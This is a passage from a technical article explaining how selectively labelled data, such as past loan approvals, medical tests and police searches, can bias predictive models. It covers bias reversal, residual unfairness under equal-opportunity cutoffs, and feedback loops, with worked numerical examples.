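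Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, write the recorded label as y × t, the medical form of Y × Z, where y is the true illness and t is 1 for a tested patient. They assume that doctors' decisions to test may depend on the patient's group and recorded features, but that the recorded features are enough to predict the illness. A model trained only on tested patients could then learn the true risk, as a lender could when approvals used only recorded features. If doctors also acted on unrecorded symptoms, the tested patients from the undertested group would tend to be sicker than their records suggested, and the model would overstate the group's risk.

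In one of Chang and Wiens's simulations, doctors tested a quarter of the patients, and the healthier of the two groups was twice as likely to get a test. A model that counted untested patients as healthy had a median AUC of 0.657, compared with 0.815 for one trained only on tested patients. Chang and Wiens then used the records of 5,301 hospital patients, about 90% of whom had had a blood culture. They treated these records as the truth and hid some outcomes according to invented testing policies. In the main comparison, training on tested patients alone did worse than a method that also estimates the outcomes of untested patients. They suggest that extrapolating from tested to untested patients was harder here than in the simulation.

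Undertesting doesn't always produce a biased model. Chang and colleagues show that if the groups have the same mix of recorded features, and the same risk for any given features, a model that doesn't use group membership will rank patients equally well in both. Such a model can't distinguish the groups, so the error from the missing tests spreads across everyone. They consider these conditions unlikely in practice, because features such as blood pressure and past use of health care tend to differ between groups.

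*Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias* (Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues, 2024) compared testing of Black and white patients in emergency departments at two US teaching hospitals, in Boston and Ann Arbor. The study matched patients by age, sex, complaint and how urgent staff had rated their case, which left 94,320 visits in Boston and 141,510 in Ann Arbor. White patients were more likely to get three of the seven tests studied, while Black patients were more likely to get a troponin test, which doctors use to detect heart damage.

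| Test | White rate minus Black rate, Boston | White rate minus Black rate, Ann Arbor |
|---|---|---|
| Complete blood count | 1.7 points | 2.0 points |
| Metabolic panel | 1.5 points | 1.9 points |
| Blood culture | 0.9 points | 0.7 points |
| Troponin | −2.1 points | −2.2 points |

These differences are small, but the blood culture gap matters more than its size suggests because only about one in ten patients had that test. The gap for blood counts in Boston was 9.1 points before matching, so most of it came from differences in age, complaints and urgency. The study could not examine why doctors ordered each test, and the remaining gaps may partly reflect real differences in need. If they also reflect undertesting, a model that treats untested patients as healthy could understate Black patients' risk of serious infection and white patients' risk of heart damage.

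### A simulation with police stops

Rambachan and Roth checked their theorems using forms from New York's Stop, Question and Frisk programme from 2008 to 2013, which record more than 350,000 searches. They limited the analysis to Black and non-Hispanic white people, and to stops that led to a search, because officers only found out whether someone had contraband by searching them.

The researchers treated the person's age, sex, build and race, and the time and place of the stop, as recorded features. The officer's stated reason for the stop stood in for the unrecorded information. Because that reason is on the form, the researchers could use it to imitate an officer's decision and then hide it from the models they were testing.

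They split the searches at random into two parts. They trained a model on the first part to predict contraband from everything on the form, including the officer's reason, and used it to decide which searches in the second part their imaginary officers would have made. If a person's predicted chance of having contraband was below the threshold for their race, the researchers treated the search as if it had never happened and hid its result. They repeated this with different pairs of thresholds, which always kept half the searches but varied the share that involved Black people from 80% to 95%. For each version of the data, they trained models on the three labels, without the officer's reason, and counted how many Black people each model placed in the riskier half.

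The results matched the theorems. As the imaginary officers became more biased, the model trained on the results of the remaining searches put fewer Black people in the riskier half. The models that predicted whether someone would be searched, or that counted unsearched people as carrying nothing, put more Black people in that half.

This is a good check that the theorems still work with a finite amount of realistic data and an ordinary statistical model. It is weaker evidence of how real police officers behave, because the researchers built the simulated officers to follow the theory, with an accurate ranking of suspects and a fixed threshold for each race. The design also keeps the total number of searches the same, so lowering the threshold for Black people means raising it for white people, which makes the white suspects who are still searched look riskier. Some of the shift in the ranking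 must come from this, whereas in Theorem 1 the predictions for white people stay fixed.

### Limits of bias reversal

Bias reversal compares a model trained on biased decisions with one trained on less biased decisions. It doesn't show that either model is fair, and Rambachan and Roth decline to judge that. A harshly screened group can gain from the distortion and still rank below the other group. In the earlier example, a higher cutoff for group C would raise its score by five points but still leave it below A's. Judging fairness requires a separate measure, as in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), which studies what selectively observed outcomes can reveal about the trade-off between fairness and accuracy. Kallus and Zhou compare how often people who would repay get loans in each group, and reach a much less favourable conclusion for the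 harshly screened group.

A score that understates risk can also harm some of the applicants it favors. In the example where everyone looks alike, all 1,000 of B's applicants get loans under the model, and half of them default. Those 500 may end up with debts and damaged credit records that they would have avoided with an accurate score.

The theorem also assumes that the officer discriminates by setting a higher bar for one group, while ranking people in both groups equally well. Rambachan and Roth acknowledge that stereotypes, or predictions that are less reliable for one group, may lead to different conclusions. For example, the earlier lender drew half of B's borrowers at random, and only 70% of them repaid. A model trained on these borrowers would score B below A, so the harshly treated group would do worse under the model as well.

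This seems a serious limitation, because an officer who is biased against a group may well be worse at judging its members. An officer who spends less time on the group's applications, or misreads how its members talk about money, would have both faults. Whether the model then favours the group depends on which fault is greater, and the repayment records alone don't show which it is.

The recorded outcomes must be accurate too. Of B's 200 borrowers in the main example, 180 repaid. If the lender had forgiven late payments in A but recorded 30 of B's late payers as defaulters, B's observed repayment rate would have fallen from 90% to 75%, and the model would have favoured A.

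In Rambachan and Roth's model, the officer alone also decides who enters the data, but real applicants can turn a loan down. If B's best applicants often went elsewhere, B's observed repayment rate would be lower than the officer's standards alone would make it. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) deals with the problem of applicants declining loans in data on personal loans in Australia.

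The theorem covers only the features for which the lender approved someone, so it doesn't apply to extrapolated scores. Rambachan and Roth also study the model an analyst would get with unlimited data and no adjustment for selection or fairness. In practice, harsh screening leaves fewer borrowers to learn from, so the favourable scores it produces may also be the least reliable.

Finally, the main result assumes that the model can use group membership, which the law may forbid. Suppose the lender in the main example has to leave it out. Everyone looks identical on paper, so the model can only pool the borrowers. Of the 600 borrowers, 500 repaid, so everyone scores 83%. If the lender had used a cutoff of 0.6 for both groups, everyone would have scored 80%. Harsher treatment of B has raised both groups' scores equally, and B no longer has an advantage over A.

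When other features partly reveal the group, the gap between the groups can move in either direction. Suppose most of group A have salaried jobs, most of group B are self-employed, and the model uses only job type. When the lender raises the bar for B, it turns away the riskiest of the B applicants it used to approve. This raises the repayment rate for their most common job type, which mainly helps B if most of them are self-employed and A if most are salaried. Rambachan and Roth show this with an abstract example of the same kind. If the recorded features reveal group membership perfectly, leaving membership out of the model makes no difference and bias reversal returns in full.

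Under the assumptions of Theorem 1, a model's ability to reconstruct race from other features helps the group that faced discrimination, contrary to the common worry that it will lead the model to discriminate. Rambachan and Roth infer that letting a model use race may sometimes reduce racial discrimination. Doing so would backfire with a model that copies past approvals, because more information about race would let it copy the officer's bias more exactly.

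### Which model earns more

A company that inherits biased data may care more about profit than about which group its model favours. *Average Profits of Prejudiced Algorithms* (Jin, 2022) compares the profits from two models, one that predicts acceptance by a past decision-maker and one that predicts success among the people they accepted. Jin studies hiring from a disadvantaged group, but the framework extends to loans. The prejudice comes from the past decision-maker. The firm using the data is impartial and may be a different organization that acquired it.

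The firm treats the score s as an applicant's true chance of success. If a good hire earns it v and a bad one costs it w, it accepts anyone for whom

s × v − (1 − s) × w > 0.

Jin shows that a firm's profits from predicting success fall steadily as the past decision-maker's prejudice grows. If the decision-maker accepted nearly everyone, there was little selection, so the scores are accurate. As prejudice increases, bias reversal inflates the scores and the firm accepts more people who fail. Profits from predicting acceptance first rise and then fall, because copying the old decisions works badly if the decision-maker accepted almost everyone or almost no one.

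The main theorem is that the two profit curves cross at exactly one level of prejudice. The firm earns more by predicting success below that level and by predicting acceptance above it. The result requires that accepting everyone would lose money. It also assumes that, at high levels of prejudice, so few of the applicants on whom the models disagree are qualified that the firm would lose money by accepting them. Jin doesn't prove the second assumption in general, but it held in simulations with several common distributions.

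At the highest levels of prejudice, the model that predicts acceptance does better because it leads the firm to accept almost no one from the group facing prejudice. In Jin's simulations, the firm earns 5 from a good hire and loses 6 on a bad one, so it accepts anyone with a score above about 0.55. The repayment model from the main example scores everyone in group B at 0.9, so a lender with the same payoffs would approve all 1,000, earning 2,500 from the half who repay and losing 3,000 on the rest, for a net loss of 500. A model that predicted approval would score them all at 0.2, so the lender would approve none of them and break even.

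A firm that took the scores at face value and chose only between these two models would therefore have a financial reason to copy past decisions where they were most prejudiced. But a lender that expected 90% of its borrowers to repay would soon notice that only half did, and could then correct the model instead of replacing it with one that rejected the whole group.

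## Why fairness-adjusted cutoffs can still disadvantage the harshly screened group

A lender can also try to make its decisions fair by keeping the scores unchanged and giving each group its own cutoff, chosen so that the same share of repayers pass in every group, as equal opportunity requires. But the lender can check those shares only among past borrowers. If it used to hold one group to a stricter standard, the new cutoffs can keep that group at a disadvantage even when every score is correct. Kallus and Zhou call the gap that remains among all applicants "residual unfairness".

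### Setting a cutoff for each group

Hardt and colleagues' method works with any existing score and doesn't require retraining the model. For each group, the lender calculates the true and false positive rates at every possible cutoff. It then sets a target, such as approving 90% of the people who repay, and finds the cutoff that meets it in each group. Raising the target means approving more people who repay but also more who default, so the lender chooses the target that minimizes the cost of its mistakes. Equal opportunity needs only one fixed cutoff per group. Equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates, so the lender may have to use a lottery to decide on some applicants with middling scores.

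Meursault, Moulton and colleagues (2022), in *One Threshold Doesn't Fit All*, used US credit-bureau records to test separate cutoffs for people in low- and moderate-income neighbourhoods and for everyone else. Under a single cutoff, people who would not default were about six percentage points less likely to pass if they lived in the poorer neighbourhoods. Separate cutoffs greatly reduced this gap but also let through more people who went on to default. Switching to a more accurate model at the same time partly offset that increase. The paper leaves open whether US law would allow such cutoffs.

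Credit-bureau records cover loans from many lenders, so unlike a lender's own records, they can include outcomes for people whom that lender declined.

### Fair among borrowers, unfair among applicants

In the earlier example, groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants with the same even spread of chances of repaying, but because the old cutoffs were 0.6 for A and 0.8 for B, the lender knows of 320 repayers in A and only 180 in B. This time, suppose the records contain everything the lender knew, so each applicant's score equals their true chance of repaying.

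In either group, 500 × (1 − θ²) people score above θ and would repay. If the old cutoff was c and the new cutoff θ is at least as high, the share of known repayers who pass is

(1 − θ²) / (1 − c²).

The lender wants this share to be 90% in both groups, which gives cutoffs of about 0.651 for A and 0.822 for B. It then applies them to 1,000 new applicants from each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
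| Old cutoff | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Known repayers | 320 | 180 |
| New cutoff | 0.651 | 0.822 |
| Known repayers who pass | 288 (90%) | 162 (90%) |
| Applicants who would repay | 500 | 500 |
| Share of them who pass | 57.6% | 32.4% |

The cutoffs look perfectly fair on past borrowers, but among applicants who would repay, those in A are nearly twice as likely as those in B to get a loan. The old policy turned away 180 people in A and 320 in B who would have repaid. These people are missing from the records, so the lender doesn't count them when it calculates how many good applicants it rejects. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) warns that records shaped by past decisions may leave out the people whom unfairness harms most.

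Here the fairness adjustment itself creates the gap. The groups are identical and the scores are correct, so any single cutoff would treat them equally. A cutoff of about 0.737 for everyone would still produce 527 loans and would approve 46% of the would-be repayers in each group. The lender would also do slightly better, with 457 repayers instead of 450.

Yet the single cutoff would fail a fairness check on past borrowers. It would approve all of B's known repayers, who all scored above 0.8, but only 71% of A's. An auditor who took these rates at face value would conclude that the single cutoff was unfair to A.

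As long as the new cutoffs are no lower than the old ones, each group's true rate equals the target multiplied by the share of its would-be repayers whom the old policy approved. That share was 64% in A and 36% in B, so a 90% target gives the 57.6% and 32.4% in the table. The gap shrinks from 28 points to 25.2 only because the lender has become stricter with everyone, and A's repayers keep the same relative advantage. If the lender aimed to approve every known repayer, the method would restore the old cutoffs exactly.

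### Measuring the gap that remains

Kallus and Zhou's measure, the "inequity of opportunity", is the difference between two groups' true positive rates. In the target population it is

ε = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a, T = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = b, T = 1).

A positive value means the policy disadvantages group b. Replacing T = 1 with Z = 1 gives the gap among past borrowers, which the adjustment sets to zero. Any gap that remains in the target population is therefore residual unfairness.

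For each group, let Δ be the true positive rate in the target population minus the rate among past borrowers, measured at that group's new cutoff. Proposition 1 in Kallus and Zhou is then

ε = Δₐ − Δ_b.

The proof subtracts B's Δ from A's. The adjustment makes the two groups' rates among past borrowers equal, so those rates cancel. In the example, Δ is 0.576 − 0.9 = −0.324 for A and 0.324 − 0.9 = −0.576 for B, so the gap is −0.324 − (−0.576) = 0.252, as in the table.

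Both groups' true rates fall well short of the 90% that the lender measured, and the unfairness comes from one falling further short than the other. If both had fallen short by the same amount, the lender would have overestimated the share of good applicants it was approving but would still have met equal opportunity.

### Strong and weak conditions

Kallus and Zhou give several conditions that guarantee residual unfairness against group b. The strong condition is that, in group a, approved repayers score lower overall than all would-be repayers, while in group b they score higher overall. "Higher overall" means that, at every cutoff, the share of approved repayers who pass is at least as large as the share of all would-be repayers who pass (first-order stochastic dominance).

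Under this condition, Δ is never negative for group a and never positive for group b. Proposition 2 shows that no pair of equal-opportunity cutoffs disadvantages group a and at least one pair disadvantages group b. Proposition 3 shows that if the differences are strict at every score between 0 and 1, every pair disadvantages group b except those that approve everyone or no one.

A lender that wants to be repaid is unlikely to meet the strong condition, because it would have to favour the worse risks in group A. In the example, the average score is 0.67 for all applicants who would repay, compared with 0.82 for A's approved repayers and 0.90 for B's. Selection raised the average in both groups, as expected of a rational lender, but more in B. Kallus and Zhou note that sufficiently irrational prejudice could break this pattern.

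Their weak condition, in Proposition 4, covers this more realistic case. It asks for a range of scores in which

Δₐ(θ) > Δ_b(θ′)

for every pair of cutoffs θ and θ′ in the range. If both groups' new cutoffs fall in this range, the policy disadvantages b. For groups A and B, the range runs from 0.6 to about 0.89, which covers every target above about 56% of known repayers. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In this example, lower targets also disadvantage B.

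Proposition 5 relaxes the condition when group a's approved repayers also have higher scores overall than group b's. Equal opportunity then never gives group a the lower cutoff, so the inequality only has to hold for pairs where θ is at least as high as θ′. The relaxed condition doesn't apply to groups A and B, because B's approved repayers have the higher scores.

The weak condition can hold even if the lender used the same standard for everyone. In group C, from the earlier example, applicants' chances of repaying are spread evenly from 0 to 0.8, and the lender approved those above 0.6, the same cutoff it used for A. It approved 175 of the 400 people in C who would repay, or 44%, compared with 64% in A. With a new cutoff of about 0.623, the lender would approve 90% of C's known repayers, but only 39% of everyone in C who would repay.

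The adjustment does help C, because using A's new cutoff of 0.651 for both groups would approve only 34% of C's would-be repayers. But to match A's 57.6%, C's cutoff would have to fall to about 0.52, which is lower than any score the lender has approved. So residual unfairness among applicants doesn't prove that the old policy held one group to a stricter standard, since it can also arise when a common standard approves fewer of one group's repayers.

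Under Proposition 7, there is no residual unfairness if past approval depended only on group membership, because the gap among past borrowers then equals the gap among applicants. In the earlier lottery, which gave loans to 40% of A and 20% of B, each group's borrowers are a random sample of its applicants. A cutoff of about 0.316 would therefore pass 90% of the repayers in both groups, including applicants who would have repaid but never got a loan. Blatant discrimination by lottery is easier to correct than a stricter standard for one group, because a lottery doesn't change the mix of people selected within each group.

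### Kallus and Zhou's experiments

Kallus and Zhou tested their results on simulated loans, credit-card records and police stops. The loan simulation had 100,000 applicants, each described by their number of bank accounts and missed payments. Half belonged to an underprivileged class with fewer accounts and more missed payments on average. Applicants with more accounts and fewer missed payments were more likely to repay, and the simulated lender used the same kind of formula to set the odds of approval.

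Although the scores were correct by construction, equal-opportunity cutoffs based on the approved loans were always harsher on the underprivileged class than cutoffs based on all applicants. The weak condition guaranteed a disadvantage for any target between 58% and 95% of known repayers. The result resembles group C's case more than group B's, because the two classes differed in creditworthiness and the adjustment compensated for too little of that difference.

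The credit-card experiment showed that the direction of the unfairness can depend on which variable the old policy used. The data, from a 1992 study, recorded whether accepted applicants later defaulted. Kallus and Zhou treated all of these cardholders as the target population and split them at the median age, about 32. They then hid some cardholders to imitate a harsher approval policy.

When they hid the 10% with the lowest incomes, cutoffs set on the remaining cardholders disadvantaged younger people, who tended to earn less. When they instead hid the 10% with the lowest income per dependent, the cutoffs disadvantaged older people. Income per dependent had almost no correlation with age group, because the older cardholders had higher incomes but also larger households. Both results hold for a range of cutoffs, but not all. The experiment applied an invented policy to real cardholders,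 and it left out everyone the card company had actually declined.

In policing, the harshly treated group is again worse off. In the earlier example of two equally law-abiding groups, each group had 950 innocent pedestrians, and police stopped 368 of them in the favoured group and 752 in the other. Suppose a new model selects people to search, with cutoffs that would wrongly search 10% of the innocent people in each group's records, which cover only people who were stopped. The model would search about 37 innocent people in the favoured group, or 4% of the 950, and about 75 in the other, or 8%.

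Kallus and Zhou looked for this effect in records of New York's Stop, Question and Frisk programme. They trained a model to predict whether a person suspected of having a weapon was innocent, and imagined using it to decide whom to stop and search. They adjusted one version for equal opportunity and another for equalized odds, then estimated what would happen if police applied each to the whole city.

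| Group | Innocent people targeted, equal opportunity | Innocent people targeted, equalized odds | Armed people missed, equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every group, in past stops | 11% | 14% | 20% |
| White, citywide | 11% | 15% | 22% |
| Black, citywide | 14% | 17% | 15% |
| Black Hispanic, citywide | 15% | 19% | 15% |
| White Hispanic, citywide | 20% | 22% | 12% |
| Other, citywide | 16% | 17% | 18% |

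With cutoffs adjusted for equal opportunity, the model wrongly targeted 11% of innocent people from every group in the past stops. Citywide, it wrongly targeted an estimated 11% of innocent white people but between 14% and 20% of innocent people in the other groups. Equalized odds narrowed the differences in wrongful targeting, but the model was more likely to miss armed people if they were white.

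The citywide estimates depend on strong assumptions, because the records include only people whom police stopped. Kallus and Zhou weighted the stops to match the city's population in each combination of race and police precinct. They assumed that within each combination, the stops were otherwise typical of the population, including in 30 indicators of the officer's reasons for suspicion.

This last assumption seems doubtful. Officers stopped people partly because they noticed something suspicious, so the average resident of a precinct should show fewer suspicious signs than the people stopped there. The figures are therefore a poor forecast of how many innocent New Yorkers such a policy would stop. They are more useful as evidence that a policy can pass a fairness check on past stops and fail it once the mix of precincts and racial groups changes.

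### Data biases that equal opportunity can correct

Other research gives more hopeful results for equal opportunity on biased data. Blum and Stangl (2020), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, study a disadvantaged group whose positive examples, such as repayers, are more likely to be missing from the data or mislabeled. They prove that training a model to minimize errors, subject to equal opportunity, can recover the best classifier for the true population.

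Suppose the best classifier would approve 900 people in group B, of whom 600 would repay and 300 would default. If two thirds of the repayers are missing from the data, 200 repayers and 300 defaulters remain, and a model trained only to minimize errors would reject all 900. Under equal opportunity, a model that rejected all of B's repayers would also have to reject all of A's, which would produce many errors on A's accurate records. With these error rates, Blum and Stangl's theorem guarantees that training under equal opportunity recovers the best classifier as long as B makes up less than three quarters of the population.

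If B makes up at most a third of the population and the best classifier is wrong less than a quarter of the time, equal opportunity protects against the bias no matter how many of B's repayers are missing or mislabelled, as long as some correctly labelled ones remain. Demographic parity fails in this setting. Equalized odds can correct for missing repayers but not for wrong labels.

The theorem assumes that the best classifier approves the same share of each group, and that its errors are equally common in both groups and unrelated to features. These assumptions imply equal repayment rates, which Blum and Stangl acknowledge may be unrealistic in some settings. But unequal repayment rates can't explain the disagreement with Kallus and Zhou, because groups A and B in the running example are identical and still end up 25 points apart.

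The crucial difference is which repayers are missing from the data. In Blum and Stangl's model, B's repayers are missing at the same rate whatever their features, so those who remain are typical of B's repayers. In *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, Sharma and Deshpande (2023) prove that under this kind of bias, every classifier has the same true positive rate on the biased data as in the full population, so it satisfies equal opportunity on one exactly when it does on the other. They also prove that Blum and Stangl's conditions are necessary as well as sufficient for recovering the best classifier.

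In the running example, 51% of B's would-be repayers score above 0.7. If half of these repayers disappeared at random, 51% of the rest would still score above 0.7. The lender's old cutoff instead removed everyone below 0.8, so 100% of the known repayers score above 0.7. A measured true positive rate is right when entry into the data is unrelated to recorded features among a group's repayers:

P(Z = 1 | X, Y = 1, A) = P(Z = 1 | Y = 1, A).

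This is a different requirement from missing at random, which protects the scores. Data can satisfy either one without the other.

| How people drop out of the records | Scores | Measured true positive rates |
|---|---|---|
| The lender declines people below a recorded score | Correct above the old cutoff | Usually wrong |
| The lender holds a separate lottery in each group | Correct | Correct |
| B's repayers go missing regardless of their features | Too low for B | Correct |
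| An officer declines people partly on unrecorded information | Usually too high | Usually wrong |

Lending can produce the pattern in Blum and Stangl's model if group B's good applicants often borrow elsewhere, and do so equally often whatever their recorded features. A lender that screens by credit score produces a different pattern because, among applicants who would repay, it is most likely to exclude those with the weakest scores.

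Liao and Naghizadeh (2022), in *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, also find that the effect of a fairness criterion depends on the type of bias. They study mistakes in labels and features, and assume that the data include everyone. If the old decision-maker wrongly labelled some qualified people in the disadvantaged group as unqualified, regardless of their features, cutoffs that meet demographic parity or equal opportunity on the data also meet that criterion in reality, but cutoffs chosen to equalize false positive rates do not. If the decision-maker instead labelled some unqualified people in the advantaged group as qualified, demographic parity and equal false positive rates still hold in reality, but equal opportunity generally does not.

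Errors in measuring the disadvantaged group's features generally undermine all of these criteria, though equal opportunity can still hold if the errors affect only unqualified people.

Liao and Naghizadeh used real credit scores to test the results on label bias. They treated the recorded repayment rates for Black and white people as correct, then artificially lowered the rates for Black people. Equal opportunity and demographic parity continued to hold, while the gap in false positive rates rose from below 0.01 to about 0.04. The cutoffs rose for both groups as the bias increased. But without any fairness criterion, even fairly mild bias would have led the lender to reject every Black applicant, so a criterion can be worth having even when its cutoffs are too strict.

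These findings don't help a lender that counts declined applicants as defaulters, because it mislabels only the applicants below its old cutoffs who would have repaid, not a random share of all who would have repaid. In the running example, the people labeled "repaid" are still the same 320 in A and 180 in B, so equal opportunity leads to the same cutoffs and the same 25-point gap.

### Reconciling residual unfairness with bias reversal

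Residual unfairness harms the group that the old policy screened harshly, while bias reversal favours it. The results are compatible because they apply to different lenders. Bias reversal occurs in Rambachan and Roth's model, where the lender has inflated scores and no fairness criterion. The lender in the running example has correct scores but uses past borrowers to choose a separate cutoff for each group, which leads to residual unfairness.

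A lender might have both problems, in which case the equal-opportunity adjustment removes the advantage that bias reversal would have given. Suppose that unrecorded information has inflated every score in group B by ten points. The cutoff that passes 90% of B's known repayers then also rises by ten points, so the lender approves the same people as it would have without the inflation. For a given target, only the ranking within each group affects who is approved. But the adjustment doesn't correct for the good applicants who are missing from the records.

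To see the combined effect, suppose the lender records only whether an applicant's file looks strong or weak. The chance that a file looks strong equals the applicant's chance of repaying, so 70% of people with a 0.7 chance of repaying have strong files. In each group, 500 applicants have strong files, and 67% of them would repay. The other 500 have weak files, and 33% of them would repay. As before, officers know each applicant's true chance of repaying and approve people whose chance is above 0.6 in group A and above 0.8 in group B.

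| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Known repayers with strong files | 261 | 163 |
| Known repayers with weak files | 59 | 17 |
| Score for a strong file | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Score for a weak file | 0.73 | 0.87 |

The scores are too high for both groups and higher for B, as bias reversal predicts. With a single cutoff of 0.85, the lender would approve everyone in B and no one in A.

Suppose the lender aims to approve 90% of known repayers in each group, choosing at random among people with equal scores where necessary. In B, people with strong files make up 90% of the known repayers, so the lender approves nearly everyone with a strong file and no one else. In A, it has to approve everyone with a strong file and about 45% of those with weak files. As a result, 82% of A's would-be repayers get loans, compared with 66% of B's, even though B has the higher scores.

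The size of the disadvantage depends on how much information the records contain. The table shows, for each group, the percentage of applicants who would repay a loan and are given one, out of all those who would repay.

| Information in the records | One cutoff of 0.85: A and B | 90% of known repayers: A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Each applicant's exact chance of repaying | 28% and 28% | 58% and 32% |
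| Whether the file looks strong or weak | 0% and 100% | 82% and 66% |
| Nothing except group membership | 0% and 100% | 90% and 90% |

If the records contain only group membership, the best the lender can do is approve a random 90% of each group. This satisfies equal opportunity, but half the borrowers will default. More detailed records make the scores more accurate, but in this example they also make the fairness adjustment less reliable, because the officers' old cutoffs more visibly affect the recorded features of known repayers.

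The effect on the harshly screened group therefore depends on how the lender uses its scores. If it applies one cutoff to everyone, bias reversal may favour that group. If it sets separate cutoffs using past borrowers, the group is likely to lose that advantage and may fall behind. A lender that must use a single cutoff can make a similar mistake if it chooses between models by comparing their true positive rates among past borrowers. It might reject a model that treats applicants equally because the model seems to favour the group with fewer known repayers.

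Filling in the missing outcomes with the model's own predictions may not solve the problem. Valdrighi and colleagues show that the error in the measured gap then depends on how many people the lender declined in each group and how wrong the predictions are for them. When the records contain only group membership, the model gives every declined applicant a repayment chance of 80% in A and 90% in B, but the true figures are 30% and 40%. Using these predictions, the lender would estimate that its old policy approved 40% of A's would-be repayers and 20% of B's, a gap of 20 points. The true figures were 64% and 36%, a gap of 28 points. Valdrighi and colleagues warn that an algorithm could reduce the measured gap through such errors without making its decisions any fairer.

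Better estimates of outcomes for people missing from the records can improve both fairness and accuracy. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2025), in *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, study bail in New York City, where judges are assigned to cases almost at random. They use this near-random assignment to correct for the missing outcomes of defendants whom judges did not release. The resulting algorithms eliminated the measured discrimination between defendants with the same potential outcomes and predicted misconduct more accurately.

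## How the effect persists over repeated lending, and what trial approvals reveal

Lenders retrain their models as new loans come in, which corrects some of their mistakes over time. If a lender approves people who are worse risks than it thought, the next model takes their defaults into account. But if it declines people who would have repaid, its records contain nothing that would correct the mistake.

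### Which mistakes correct themselves

Two new groups, D and E, each have 1,000 applicants in every round of lending. Their recorded features place them in five bands of equal size, and each band has the same true repayment rate in both groups. The lender earns 30 when a borrower repays and loses 70 when one defaults, so it breaks even at a repayment rate of 70% and approves any band it expects to exceed that rate. It should approve the top two bands in each group, but its first model overestimates repayment rates by ten percentage points for everyone in D and underestimates them by ten for everyone in E.

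| True repayment rate | D, first prediction | D, after round one | E, first prediction | E, after round one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 95%, approve | 85%, approve | 75%, approve | 85%, approve |
| 75% | 85%, approve | 75%, approve | 65%, decline | 65%, decline |
| 65% | 75%, approve | 65%, decline | 55%, decline | 55%, decline |
| 55% | 65%, decline | 65%, decline | 45%, decline | 45%, decline |
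| 45% | 55%, decline | 55%, decline | 35%, decline | 35%, decline |

In round one, the lender makes 600 loans in D, and 450 borrowers repay. It makes 200 loans in E, and 170 repay. It then replaces its prediction for each band it lent to with the repayment rate it observed. D's middle band turns out to be unprofitable, so the lender stops approving applicants in it. The lender keeps its prediction of 65% for E's second band because nobody in that band got a loan.

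In round two the lender makes 400 loans in D, 320 of which are repaid, and the same 200 in E. Every later round is identical. Each time, the lender turns away 200 people in E, 150 of whom would have repaid, while approving people just like them in D. Monitoring won't reveal the problem, because every prediction the lender can check against an outcome is now correct.

This lender is stuck because it updates each band separately. If its model had a single adjustment for the whole of E, the good results in the top band would raise all of E's predictions by ten points, and the second band would get loans in round two. Real models fall between these two cases. How far they recover depends on how much the lender can learn about the people it declined from the outcomes of those it approved.

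The same asymmetry limits how long bias reversal can last. An inflated score, like group B's 90% in the earlier example, leads to loans whose outcomes correct it, as long as loan officers no longer add their own judgement. A score that is too low can prevent the loans that would correct it.

Smaller groups are more exposed to this trap because a few chance defaults lower their repayment rate more. Suppose applicants of a certain type repay 75% of the time in each of two groups. The lender has lent to 400 of them from one group and 25 from the other, and it will keep lending to each group only if at least 70% of those borrowers repaid. By chance alone, it will wrongly stop lending to the first group about 1% of the time and to the second about 27% of the time.

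In *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) prove that a lender using fixed cutoffs never reaches the best policy if its first policy is stricter than the best one and no update approves the kinds of people whom the previous policy declined. Some common learning methods change a model only when it makes errors on its training data, so a lender using them keeps declining the same kinds of people if its model fits past borrowers perfectly. This is an extreme case, because no lending model predicts every default, but the lender in the example above behaves in much the same way.

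Kilbertus and colleagues also simulated a new bank using real distributions of US credit scores, with 80% white and 20% Black applicants. The bank needed 70% of its borrowers to repay. When it started with a cutoff score of 650 or higher, the model it then trained made essentially useless decisions, even with plenty of data. More lenient starting cutoffs could lead to nearly optimal decisions.

### Exclusion without prejudice

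Komiyama and Noda (2020), in *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning*, show that a group can stay shut out even when nobody is prejudiced and the groups are identical. Their model is about hiring. Firms take turns to hire one worker each from a fresh set of candidates, and they all share data on how past hires performed. A firm predicts a candidate's skill as

predicted skill = x · θ̂,

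where x is the candidate's recorded characteristics and θ̂ is a set of weights estimated from past hires in the same group. The true weights are the same for both groups, but the firms don't know that. They estimate them separately because the same exam score or recommendation letter might mean different things for different groups.

Firms hire from both groups at first. After that, each firm picks the candidate it predicts will perform best. If the first few minority hires happened to do badly, the estimated weights for that group will be too low. Minority candidates then rarely rank first, so firms hire few of them and learn little more about the group. Komiyama and Noda use "perpetual underestimation" for the case where firms never hire from the group again.

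Whether this happens depends on the mix of candidates. Suppose each firm chooses between one majority and one minority candidate. Sometimes the majority candidate is so weak that the firm hires the minority candidate despite the low prediction, and that worker's performance improves later predictions. Komiyama and Noda prove that the total skill lost through bad choices then grows roughly with the square root of the number of hires, so the average loss per hire shrinks towards zero.

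If there are many majority candidates, at least one of them is nearly always good enough to win. The second theorem covers a single minority candidate and more than log₂ N majority candidates, where N is the number of hires (for 1,000 hires, ten are enough). In that case, the chance of permanent exclusion falls only very slowly, if at all, as N increases, and the expected loss grows almost in proportion to N. In simulations with two minority candidates per round, permanent exclusion was rare with two majority candidates and became more common as that number rose to 10, 30 and 100.

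This result carries over to lending only in part. A firm in the model has one job to fill, so candidates compete for it. A lender with enough money can approve everyone above its cutoff, so a larger majority would not crowd anyone out. The minority would still be at a disadvantage if the lender started with fewer records of minority borrowers.

### Thin credit files

Exclusion can also persist through an applicant's credit file. A person who can't get credit has fewer accounts and a shorter history to show the next lender, which the industry calls a thin file. Even if that lender has an accurate model and applies the same standard to everyone, it has less evidence to judge this applicant by.

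Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, measured how much less accurate US credit scores are for minority and low-income people. They linked 2009 to 2017 records for 50 million anonymized people from the credit bureau TransUnion to marketing and property data. They inferred minority status from names and addresses, and counted people in the bottom quarter of estimated income as low-income.

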